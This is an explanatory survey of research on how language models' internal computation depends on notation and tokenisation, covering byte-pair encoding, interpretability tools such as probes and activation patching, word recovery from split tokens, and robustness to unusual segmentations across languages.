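# How far a language model's internal computation depends on the notation it was trained on

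## What is a notation to a language model, and how can dependence on it be measured?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Engineers train it on a very large corpus of text by adjusting its internal numbers so that the pieces that actually came next receive higher probabilities. All of that text is written in some notation, a system of symbols for recording content, such as decimal digits, the Cyrillic script, the programming language Python, or the letters and numbers used in chess records. Most content can be written in more than one notation. For example, twelve can be written as "12", "twelve", "XII" or, in binary, "1100", and someone who can read all four will usually convert numbers to the one they prefer before doing arithmetic.

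It is hard to tell from a trained model's answers whether it does anything comparable, because a model that adds correctly in both digits and words may use one method for both or a different method for each. Researchers therefore examine its internal computation. If they find a mechanism for addition, they also want to know whether it handles addition in general or only addition in Arabic numerals given to the model three digits at a time.

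### From characters to a prediction

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, the units of text that a model receives and emits, so the model never receives individual characters as such. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) explain that each vocabulary entry has an integer ID, which picks out one row in a table of vectors, and that this row is the token's embedding. *TokSuite* uses 1337 as its example for numbers. The tokeniser of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, groups digits in threes and splits 1337 into "133" and "7", while other tokenisers split it into four single digits. The string "1337+1=" is therefore five tokens under the first scheme and seven under the second.

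The IDs are arbitrary labels. The model gains nothing if "7" and "8" have neighbouring IDs, and shuffling all the IDs before training would do no harm. The IDs also don't preserve the shapes of the symbols. One test in *TokSuite* replaces the Latin letter "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like it, which gives the model different tokens even though a human reader sees no change. A notation, to a language model, is therefore which IDs appear and which other IDs appear around them. The model can learn that 133 is one less than 134, or that it contains the digit 3 twice, only from the contexts in which the tokens occur.

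The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position the model holds one vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds a correction to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + what attention heads bring in + what MLP neurons add

An attention head copies information from one position to another, so the position of "=" can receive information about the "7" and the "1" before it. MLP neurons work on each position separately. Each neuron responds to some combination of features in the hidden state and adds a fixed vector to that state, scaled by the strength of its response. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. With three-digit groups, the correct next token after "1337+1=" is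 "133", and the "8" comes on the next pass, after "133" has joined the input. With single digits, the answer takes four passes. A circuit is a small set of heads and neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### How frequency makes a unit

Most vocabularies come from an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, which began as a method of data compression. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation systems, which could not handle rare words because their vocabularies held only 30,000 to 50,000 whole words. The algorithm starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in the corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this a set number of times.

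Sennrich and colleagues give a four-word corpus small enough to work through by hand: "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of each word. At the start, the pairs "e" and "s", "s" and "t", and "t" and the dot each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The published code breaks ties by taking the pair it encountered first. Ten rounds go as follows.

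| Round | Pair | Count | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

"Newest" is now a single token, and so is "low". "Widest" takes three (wi, d, est·) and "lower" takes four (low, e, r and the dot). "Lowest", which is not in the corpus, becomes low and est·. The method is attractive because it can spell unseen words from familiar parts in this way. If we swap the counts of "lower" and "newest" and run the same ten rounds, "lower" becomes one token and "newest" splits into four. The procedure uses no information about meaning or grammar. It found the English ending "-est" and the string "wi" only because both are common in the corpus.

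Real vocabularies depend on how often strings appear in the training text. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokeniser trained on web pages is more likely to have a token for the typing error "teh" than one trained on edited prose. Hand-written rules also shape the vocabulary. Most pipelines first split the text at spaces and forbid merges across the split, so "New York" can never be one token, however often it appears. Another such rule groups digits into threes. A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary; it reads and writes the bytes that encode the text.

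### The symbols and the cuts

A segmentation is a way of splitting a string into tokens, and the one the tokeniser returns is the canonical segmentation. Segmentation is distinct from notation, since the numeral 1337 is in the same notation whether it is split into two tokens or four, and "7" and "seven" are different notations even if each is a single token. People often confuse the two, which makes much of the evidence on models hard to interpret. Sennrich and colleagues had to handle them separately because English and Russian use different alphabets, and the algorithm would split the same name differently in each. They transliterated the Russian vocabulary into Latin letters, learned the merges on both languages together, then converted the merges back into Cyrillic. The Russian text stayed in Cyrillic but was split more consistently with the English.

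How a tokeniser splits text can matter a good deal for numbers. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, reports that this model's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left. The token "133" therefore stands for 1,330 in the numeral 1337 and for 133,000 in 133700. To determine which value applies, the model has to use the length of the numeral, and that information is at other token positions.

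*Tokenization counts* (2024) tested what happens when digits are grouped from the right. The commercial model's interface accepted only text, so the experimenters forced this grouping by inserting a comma after every third digit from the right. With eight solved examples in the prompt, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, a large effect for a change that leaves the quantities the same. But a comma is also a symbol, and people write numbers as "1,337", so the intervention changed the notation as well as the segmentation. The experimenters ran controls to test other explanations. A cleaner comparison needs models that differ only in their tokeniser, such as the fourteen in *TokSuite*.

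### How deep could the dependence go?

If one copy of a model were trained on ordinary text and another on the same text with every numeral in binary, the two would differ, in the mildest case, only in their lowest and highest layers. The lowest layers would turn digits into an internal form for the quantity that both copies share, the highest would turn the result back into digits, and the layers between would match.

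Notation could also affect how the model represents quantities and concepts. The decimal model might store a number as its last digit and rough size, which would place 17 and 27 close together. The binary model might store a list of bits, which would not necessarily place them close together. Notation could also affect the steps the model uses to compute an answer. For example, one model might add column by column and carry, while the other looks up sums memorized during training.

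These possibilities do not always imply one another. Column addition works in any base, so two models could follow the same steps with different representations of numbers. Two models could also represent numbers the same way but compute with them differently, so evidence that their representations are alike is at most weak evidence that their calculations are alike.

### What each tool can prove

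The most common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) write the linear version as Wh + b, where h is a hidden state, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The largest entry of the result gives the predicted label. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information in an accessible form. Zhang and McCoy observe that if a network summed one vector for each number in a sequence, then 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would produce the same hidden state. In a place-value notation, 217 and 271 would then be indistinguishable, so a probe that detects a 7 somewhere shows much less than one that detects a 7 in the units place.

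Finding a repeating pattern in number embeddings is also no substitute for testing them with a probe. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved that number embeddings can contain an arbitrarily strong repeating pattern even when no linear classifier can sort the numbers by remainder noticeably better than chance.

The logit lens, which needs no training, multiplies a hidden state from the middle of the network by the output matrix, as if that layer were the last, to produce a ranking of tokens. If English words top the ranking in a middle layer while the model processes a French sentence, this suggests that the model may be using English internally. But the method can only return vocabulary entries, so a quantity held in a form that matches no token will look like noise. An English word may also rank first merely because it is the closest token to a concept that belongs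 to neither language.

To find out what a hidden state does, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model on "5+1=" and on "5+2=", copy a hidden state from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes from 6 to 7. If it does, the copied vector carried the number to be added. The second run can also be in words, such as "five plus two is". If a vector from that run changes the answer to the sum in digits in the same way, the later layers handle both notations in a common form, at least at that point. The choice of layer matters, since a patch near the final layer may carry over only the finished answer. Zhang and McCoy went further by replacing the hidden states of six small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences with states constructed from a formula. The networks still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average.

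Component ablation switches off a head, a neuron or a direction in the hidden state and measures how much the model's performance drops. A drop shows that the computation depends on that part, but not what the part does. If performance doesn't drop, that may only mean that another part took over.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, combined probing with ablation to test whether a model uses the information that can be read out of it. They trained a probe on one language model's hidden states to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66% of the time. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the procedure. Switching off a single attention head changed up to 63.3% of answers in one small model, though on only 30 problems, and Usama and Chang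 attribute such figures to the head's general importance. They conclude that the models encode correctness without using it. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, and removing such a faint signal could hardly have changed much. Regardless of this experiment, a probe can succeed at reading information from a model's vectors even if no later layer reads the same directions. A model may well encode which script a word came in without ever using that information.

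Unlike the methods above, which examine a finished model, corpus ablation changes the training data. Researchers train matched models on versions of the corpus from which they have removed or altered one property. Fu and colleagues did this for numbers, using models of about 300 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The first version limited how many numerals each training sequence could contain (in the strictest case, one), to keep the model from learning how numerals occur together. The second cut the text into windows as short as two tokens. The third swapped numbers between passages, which broke the link between numbers and the words around them. The fourth replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies. If some structure in the embeddings still appears after the random draw, frequencies alone are enough to produce it, which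 inspecting a single trained model could not establish. However, corpus ablation requires a training run for every question, which keeps the models small, and the altered text may differ in some way nobody intended.

### Surface patterns or a common representation?

One long-standing expectation is that a model trained on text learns patterns of symbols, and that whatever structure it acquires belongs to the text and its notation. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 paper on form and meaning for a related argument, that learning from text alone may not be enough to recover the structure of what we perceive. This argument is about what text leaves out, and it does not strictly entail anything about a model's circuits, but anyone who accepts it would not be surprised to find separate circuits for "7" and "seven".

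Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) expect the opposite. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that networks with different architectures, training objectives and even kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons: fewer representations will work for every task as a network has to perform more of them, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions, more strongly as they get larger.

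Behind this stands an idealised proof. Suppose the world is a series of discrete events, and each kind of data records every event in its own symbols, one to one. Consider a learner that places items according to how much more often they occur near each other than chance would have it. The similarity between two items then approaches

log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ]

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability of meeting a and b together. A one-to-one change of symbols leaves all these probabilities as they were, so learners on either kind of data arrive at the same similarities.

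A change of notation comes closer to this ideal than the change from pictures to captions that Huh and colleagues mostly discuss, because converting a number from decimal to binary loses no information. They also cite work in which an encoder trained on English functioned with a decoder trained on French. But the proof assumes one symbol per event, and a tokeniser may spread a number over several tokens. People also do not use notations interchangeably, so "seven" appears in different contexts from "7" in real text. Even a lossless change of notation can make learning much harder. Koepke and colleagues point out that writing an image's pixel values as text would lose no information but would remove the structure that makes images useful to learn from.

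The measurements behind the hypothesis have been challenged over the past two years. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then calculated the share that the two lists had in common. Better language models scored higher, but the top score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with most of the structure unexplained.

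Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some popular similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wide vectors produce chance similarities, and taking the best match among many layers inflates the score further. To correct for this, they shuffle which caption goes with which image, recompute the score many times, and count only the amount by which the original score exceeds the shuffled ones. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in another, and its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. So more capable models do agree more on which items are neighbours, and Gröger and colleagues regard this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

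Koepke and colleagues make a harsher criticism, which is that with only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because the pool contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million, agreement between text and images fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. This suggests that text and images share only broad categories. The newest reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by You, Jang and colleagues (2026), disputes that the agreement is merely local. They linked all the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them all, and found that models also converge on which items are linked. When they required the lengths of the links to match too, agreement weakened and the trend with ability flattened.

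Philosophers of representation have raised different objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data, but finds the Platonic reading unmotivated because a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not determine what that structure represents.

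These measurements compare where models place items but not what the models then do with them, which is the more pressing gap for notation. Usama and Chang compared stages of processing in language models and report a CKA of 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on an answer and 0.274 after. These figures are weak evidence, because the scores were uncorrected and, in their own control, untrained networks with random parameters came out more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Fu and colleagues tested whether two models with similar-looking representations of a particular concept have learned the same working structure. They found that for numbers this is sometimes not the case, even between models trained on identical text.

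## Do models put words back together from token fragments?

Most tokenisers split a long or rare word into several tokens, and the pieces often have little to do with its meaning. *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) gives the example of "detokenization", which GPT-4 receives as "det", "oken" and "ization", to show how a tokeniser can hide the meaningful parts "de" and "token". Capital letters also change the split. GPT-4 receives "encodings" as "enc" and "odings", but "ENCODINGS" as "EN", "COD" and "INGS". If a model combines such pieces into one representation of the word, its later computation can be the same for both versions; otherwise, the tokeniser's choices affect the computation through to the last layer.

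### The inner lexicon

Earlier studies of models' internals suggested that they do combine token fragments into words. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a model merges the vectors of several tokens into a representation of the whole word, and calls the store of these representations an inner lexicon. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) looks for indirect evidence of this merging. If information about the individual tokens disappears, the model may have replaced them with a single item. According to Haslett's summary of this research, the merging happens in the early layers, and several of the researchers argue that it protects models from the effects of badly placed token boundaries.

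Both groups worked mainly with text segmented in the usual way, so their results have another possible explanation. "Enc" followed by "odings" appears many times in training data, and a model may have memorised what the pair stands for. That memory would not help it with any other segmentation of the word. To rule this out, researchers have to give the model segmentations that its tokeniser never produces.

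The same text can be split into tokens in many ways. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of a vocabulary containing every single letter plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The word "revolution" then has nine valid segmentations: the single token, and eight combinations in which "re", "ol" and "ution" each appear either whole or as letters. The tokeniser always returns the single token. With a real vocabulary, the number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

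Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested such segmentations on a range of tasks in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). According to Ghosh and Jyothi's *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), Zheng and Liu's team found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions cope remarkably well in English, and suspected that this ability arises during fine-tuning rather than in the original training. Steger and colleagues, however, cite the same experiments as evidence that random segmentations significantly reduce performance.

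### Words spelled out one character at a time

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind this ability. They tested Google's Gemma-2-9B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on questions from four multiple-choice sets on science and common sense, with the text split into single characters. They did no extra training, so the models relied on what they had learned from ordinary segmentation.

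To find out whether the words reappear inside the model, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every character position, with the table of input embeddings in place of the output matrix, and kept the five tokens that matched best. They then pooled the candidates from all positions in a layer and computed a recovery score:

recovery = (distinct canonical tokens found in the pool) / (distinct canonical tokens in the text)

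Suppose the tokeniser normally splits "What is natural gas?" into five tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. If three of them appear in the pool at layer 10, that layer scores 60%.

A long question gives hundreds of candidates per layer, so a word could appear by chance at an unrelated position. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only candidates from a word's own characters. The scores were slightly lower, but the pattern across layers and models stayed the same. The pattern also held when they kept only the best match, or as many as twenty.

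The table gives each model's accuracy with normal segmentation, the change in percentage points when the text is split into characters, and the recovery score of the best layer.

| Model | Question set | Normal accuracy (%) | Change with characters | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | ARC-Easy | 96.8 | −3.5 | 96.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ARC-Challenge | 90.6 | −4.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CommonsenseQA | 80.7 | −5.9 | 96.4 |
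| Gemma-2-9B | OpenbookQA | 87.8 | −7.8 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 95.6 | −2.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 91.6 | −4.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 85.3 | −9.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OpenbookQA | 86.6 | −8.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Easy | 88.6 | −35.8 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Challenge | 76.6 | −33.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CommonsenseQA | 73.9 | −33.4 | 55.9 |
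| Llama-3.2-3B | OpenbookQA | 77.0 | −30.8 | 58.6 |

All three models recover at least half of the tokens, though a recovered word might be a by-product that the model never uses. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing it. For a word whose output embedding is w, they changed the hidden state h at each of the word's characters to

h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

where ⟨h, w⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. If w has length one, this deletes exactly the part of h that points in the word's direction and leaves the rest alone. They applied the change from some chosen layer up to the last. Accuracy fell sharply if they started in the early layers, where words first become recoverable, and hardly at all if they started late. An early start also means more layers with something deleted, however, so part of the extra damage may come from the amount of interference. Deleting an unrelated word's direction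 in the same places would show how much of it is specific to the word.

Attention heads have to bring a word's characters together, so Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the characters of each word and left all other attention intact. Blocking it from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy a lot, while blocking it only in later layers had much less effect. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery scores in all three models.

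They also tried this on a single word. When "What is the capital of France?" was spelled out in characters, one model gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. After they blocked attention among the six letters of "France", "Paris" fell to 18%, with "Rome" at 17%, "Berlin" at 12% and "Madrid" at 7%. The model was plainly still answering a question about capital cities but no longer identifying the country, although a few less likely answers, such as "Toronto" and "Frankfurt", aren't capitals. This is good evidence, though from only one example, that the blocking interferes with assembling the word rather than disrupting the model in general.

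### Why does Qwen do so well?

Qwen has the lowest word recovery on every question set, yet it loses about as little accuracy as Gemma, which recovers nearly everything. Llama recovers more than Qwen on all four sets but loses over 30 points of accuracy on each. If putting words back together made a model robust, we would expect Llama to lose less accuracy than Qwen.

For Llama, timing explains a good deal. In the table, Llama's best layers come late. Only about a quarter of the tokens are recoverable in its early layers, and most of the others appear in the middle-to-late ones. Yang and colleagues found that deleting that early quarter did great damage, while deleting words in the later layers made almost no difference. By then, the model seems to have done most of its work on the question, so words recovered that late don't help.

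The timing of word recovery doesn't explain why Qwen loses so little. Mistral-7B, a French model that Yang and colleagues added for comparison, recovers words in much the same pattern as Qwen, but it loses 58.4 points on ARC-Easy where Qwen loses 2.3. Size matters within a family, and Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lose 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, with the larger ones recovering more words early. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen loses far less than the Llama model of the same size. Yang and colleagues also considered whether a model shares one table between input and output embeddings, and whether each position can attend only to a limited window of text. They found that neither explains the differences between families, and they leave the question open.

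The score may miss part of what Qwen does, because it counts a word only if a hidden state resembles the embedding of that word's token. Qwen's score also depends heavily on length. It recovers 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five characters or more, while Gemma stays above 80% at every length. Science questions depend on long words, and it's hard to see how Qwen could answer 93% of ARC-Easy and 88% of ARC-Challenge correctly from characters if it had failed to put most of those words together. It may hold them in a form that doesn't match its own embeddings. Qwen may also do more by reasoning directly over characters than Yang and colleagues allow. They conclude that robustness does not come from such reasoning, which fits Gemma well but goes beyond the evidence for Qwen.

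### The same bytes, segmented differently

These experiments used fully trained models, so they can't show when the tolerance develops. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tracked it through the training of OLMo-2-7B, an Allen Institute for AI model with checkpoints saved at many stages. They took prompts from HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and selected each token with a probability of one half. Where possible, they replaced each selected token with a random sequence of shorter tokens that spells the same text, which they call retokenisation. Unlike the commas in the earlier arithmetic experiment, retokenisation changes the segmentation without changing the notation, because the bytes of the prompt stay the same.

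At each layer, they subtracted the canonical prompt's hidden state at the last token from the retokenised prompt's. Over many retokenisations of the same prompt, the length of the average difference measures the shift that all the unusual segmentations share, and the variance measures how much the differences vary between segmentations. Both became much smaller during pretraining but did not disappear, except that the average shift grew in the last layer, layer 32.

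Jain and colleagues conclude that the network suppresses differences of segmentation in its early and middle layers and accentuates them at the end, but their measurements are weaker evidence than this suggests. In this model, layer 32 differs from layer 31 only by a normalisation, which rescales the vector and multiplies each component by a learned factor. If the trend can reverse there, the raw distances must depend strongly on the scale of the vectors, which can change during training for reasons unrelated to segmentation. Typing errors, which do change the text, produced the same pattern of shrinking shifts with growth in the last layer, so the model may have become more tolerant of small disturbances in general.

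A different test by Jain and colleagues avoids these problems. They showed the model a Wikipedia passage in an unusual segmentation, told it that the next text was identical, and measured how well it predicted the passage in canonical form. Without the first copy, the average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token) was about 2.5 nats per token, equivalent to a typical probability of 8%. With it, the average was about 0.06 nats, equivalent to 94%. The benefit grew during pretraining. So the model learns to recognise the same text under a segmentation it rarely or never sees. This doesn't show that it assembles words, because knowing how its tokens are spelled might be enough.

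### Different answers to the same question

Even when a model recognises the text, its answer often changes with the segmentation. Jain and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B on HumanEval, on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), and on a version of GSM8K in which the model has to write a Python function that returns the answer. They gave the model each problem in its canonical form and in 150 retokenised forms. The model always chose its most probable next token, so any variation in the answers came from the segmentation.

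On average, unusual segmentations made the answers worse, and code suffered most. More of the programming problems became unreliable, and the damage grew with the share of tokens that the researchers split. Yet some problems came out right only under an unusual segmentation. Jain and colleagues measured this with the chance that at least one of k segmentations gives a correct answer. If c of n runs succeed, that chance is

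1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 15 successes in 151 runs, one try succeeds 10% of the time, but ten tries contain at least one success 66% of the time. The resulting curves climb with k on all the benchmarks, as they must whenever different segmentations lead to different answers, so the climb says little about whether unusual segmentations are useful.

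Jain and colleagues tried 256 random segmentations of each of five hard programming problems, and only 20 in total led to a working program. Starting from these 20, they merged split tokens back together one pair at a time and kept each merge only if the new program still passed its tests. For three of the problems, this produced 459 more successful segmentations but never reached the canonical one. For the other two, it produced none. In at least those three cases, success didn't depend on one particular segmentation.

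The programs also differed in structure. Jain and colleagues compared them as syntax trees, ignoring variable names, and found about as much variety among correct programs from retokenised prompts as among those produced by sampling the model's output at random. A change in segmentation can therefore lead a model to solve the problem differently. But retokenising the prompt is a poor practical method for finding solutions, since random sampling and adding typing errors to the prompt each found more.

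Success under unusual segmentations rose early in pretraining, then rose steeply when the developers fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers. This is consistent with what Zheng and colleagues suggested, that the later training matters. But success with canonical prompts rose at the same points, and Jain and colleagues regard tolerance of segmentation as part of general competence rather than a separate skill. Of the models they tested, Qwen3-8B had the smallest gap in success between canonical and unusual segmentations, which makes Qwen's high tolerance in the character experiments seem less likely to be due to chance.

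### When the fragments affect the meaning

The experiments so far mostly concern common English words, which a model has had many chances to learn as units. Chinese characters are a harder test. Many contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning, such as the "grass" radical in the characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎). A model doesn't receive a character's shape, but its tokens can still reflect the radical. UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text as bytes, usually uses three bytes for a Chinese character, and Haslett explains that it arranges characters by radical. Characters with the same radical therefore often begin with the same two bytes, which byte-pair encoding may merge into a token. GPT-4 receives 茶 as token 91994 followed by 114, and 茎 as 91994 followed by 236.

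A character's first token is a useful but unreliable clue to its semantic radical. Two characters picked at random share a radical about 2% of the time, but two that begin with the same token share one about 70% of the time in GPT-4 and about 94% in GPT-4o. There are exceptions. For example, 骆 ("camel") and 骶 ("tailbone") begin with the same GPT-4o token, but 骆 has the "horse" radical and 骶 has the "bone" radical. Haslett used such exceptions to separate the influence of the radical from that of the token, pairing each character with others that shared its radical, its first token, both or neither.

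Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether pairs of characters shared a semantic radical. All three models did better than chance. But a shared first token raised the probability of a "yes" by 22 percentage points for GPT-4, 43 for Llama and 54 for GPT-4o, after controlling for whether the radicals matched and how similar the meanings were. GPT-4o and Llama were more likely to answer "yes" to pairs that shared a first token but not a radical, such as the characters for "camel" and "tailbone", than to pairs that shared a radical but not a first token.

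Haslett also asked the models to rate similarity in meaning from 1 to 5 without mentioning radicals, since a question about radicals might prompt a model to use the parts of a character. Pairs with the same first token were rated higher, by 0.59 points for GPT-4, 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama. If the models had replaced the fragments with a clean representation of each character, sharing a token shouldn't have affected the ratings.

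These results measure only the models' answers, so they don't show which layers the fragments influence. They are compatible with word recovery. GPT-4o and Llama 3 have single tokens for most common characters, so the characters they split into several tokens tend to be rare. A model can only restore a word it has learned, and when it has learned little about a character, the first token is a reasonable guide. Haslett and Cai (2025) found in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* that, in 41 languages, words that share a token are closer in meaning than chance or word length would predict. A model that ignored the information in fragments would therefore sometimes do worse.

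Longer tokens don't solve the problem, because they hide information too. In further experiments, Haslett found that models were less accurate on Chinese characters with their own token than on those split into several tokens. Mismatches between tokens and suffixes also led the same three models to put words in the wrong categories in 12 European languages.

### Twenty-seven languages

Ghosh and Jyothi tested how far the tolerance seen in English extends to other languages. They used 27 languages and six question sets, and chose each prompt's segmentation uniformly at random from all the valid ones. Pruning or replacing a trained model's vocabulary creates the same situation, since the model then receives familiar text in unfamiliar pieces. The table shows the average loss as a share of each model's normal accuracy.

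| Model | Loss with random segmentation | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Unusual segmentations tend to be longer than canonical ones, and the extra length alone might make the input harder for a model. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test with segmentations within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the performance loss remained, so the position of the cuts matters apart from length.

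These averages combine very different results across languages. On science questions, Qwen3-8B lost almost no accuracy in English even when the text was split nearly into single characters, but its accuracy fell considerably more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Languages that the tokeniser already splits into many tokens per word were generally more sensitive to changes in segmentation. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine other languages, including Tamil and Bengali, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into characters, so there are hardly any alternative segmentations to try.

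This is roughly what we would expect if models restore words that they know as units, since English words are far more likely to have their own tokens. But English also dominates the training text, and Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of more training text.

Ghosh and Jyothi also took the final-layer hidden state at the last token of each sentence and checked whether the closest sentence in another language was its translation. Random segmentation made this matching less accurate in all three models. Accuracy fell most for Thai, and changed relatively little for Chinese, Japanese and Korean when the text was split into characters. They take this as evidence that segmentation affects the model's representation of meaning. But the model uses the final layer to predict the next token, and in OLMo it was the only layer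 where the shift due to segmentation grew during training. The same comparison in a middle layer might well give a different result.

### Training on more than one segmentation

Training a model on only one segmentation of each text does little to teach it that other segmentations are equivalent. To test whether more varied training would help, Steger and colleagues first fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on puzzles about the letters in words. Its accuracy was 94% with canonical segmentation and fell by 29.8 percentage points with randomly drawn segmentations. They then trained it on the same puzzles with some of the tokens split at random, using a method called StochasTok. The drop shrank to 11.7 points with one split for every ten tokens, and to 0.5 points with one for every two. The added splits didn't reduce accuracy on canonical text.

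StochasTok splits a token in two and may then split the pieces again, so it can't produce some segmentations. For example, it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if the vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution". When Steger and colleagues sampled uniformly from all segmentations with a given number of splits, the loss at the lowest rate fell from 11.7 to 4.8 points.

Steger and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama ten solved puzzles in its prompt, without changing its parameters. On randomly segmented puzzles, it scored 70.3% when the solved examples were in canonical form and 81.7% when they were randomly segmented too. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model to read fragments from scratch, so it seems to have had some of the ability already.

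Ghosh and Jyothi report that training on varied segmentations of English science questions also helps in other languages, but their figures show almost no gain in tolerance of random segmentation. Their best scheme raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random segmentations. The relative loss was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after. Training on thirty copies of the same questions in canonical form gave most of the same improvement, so the model had mainly become better at the questions. The model's loss was already small before training, and the training set had only 1,116 questions, compared with 10,000 in the letter-puzzle experiment.

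Steger and colleagues also tested how training on varied segmentations affects a model's internal vectors. They fed in 50 alternative segmentations of each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens and measured how far apart the resulting vectors were at every layer. Before measuring, they scaled all vectors to length one, which avoids the problem with scale in the OLMo measurements. On average, the vectors were closer together in the models trained on varied segmentations.

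## How do models know the letters inside a token?

Even a model that has recovered a whole word from its fragments has no direct access to the letters. If "strawberry" is a single token, the model can't tell from the token's ID that the word has ten letters or that three of them are r. Yet large models can usually spell the word on request, so they must have learned the spelling from the text in which the token occurs.

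### Clues to spelling in ordinary text

Some texts spell words out or list them alphabetically, but such passages are rare because readers can already see the letters in a word. Most of the evidence about a token's letters is probably indirect, and comes for example from the different ways a tokeniser splits similar strings. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, give the example of "dictionary". The GPT tokeniser they examined keeps the word as one token after a space, but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without the space. It splits the plural into "diction" and "aries" after a space, and the typing error "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary".

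These sequences occur in similar contexts, so a model that relates them will make better predictions. It could memorise each relation separately, but encoding the letters inside each token would cover all the relations, including those involving segmentations that were not in its training data. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like this has more than 200 segmentations, counting those of its inflected forms and misspellings.

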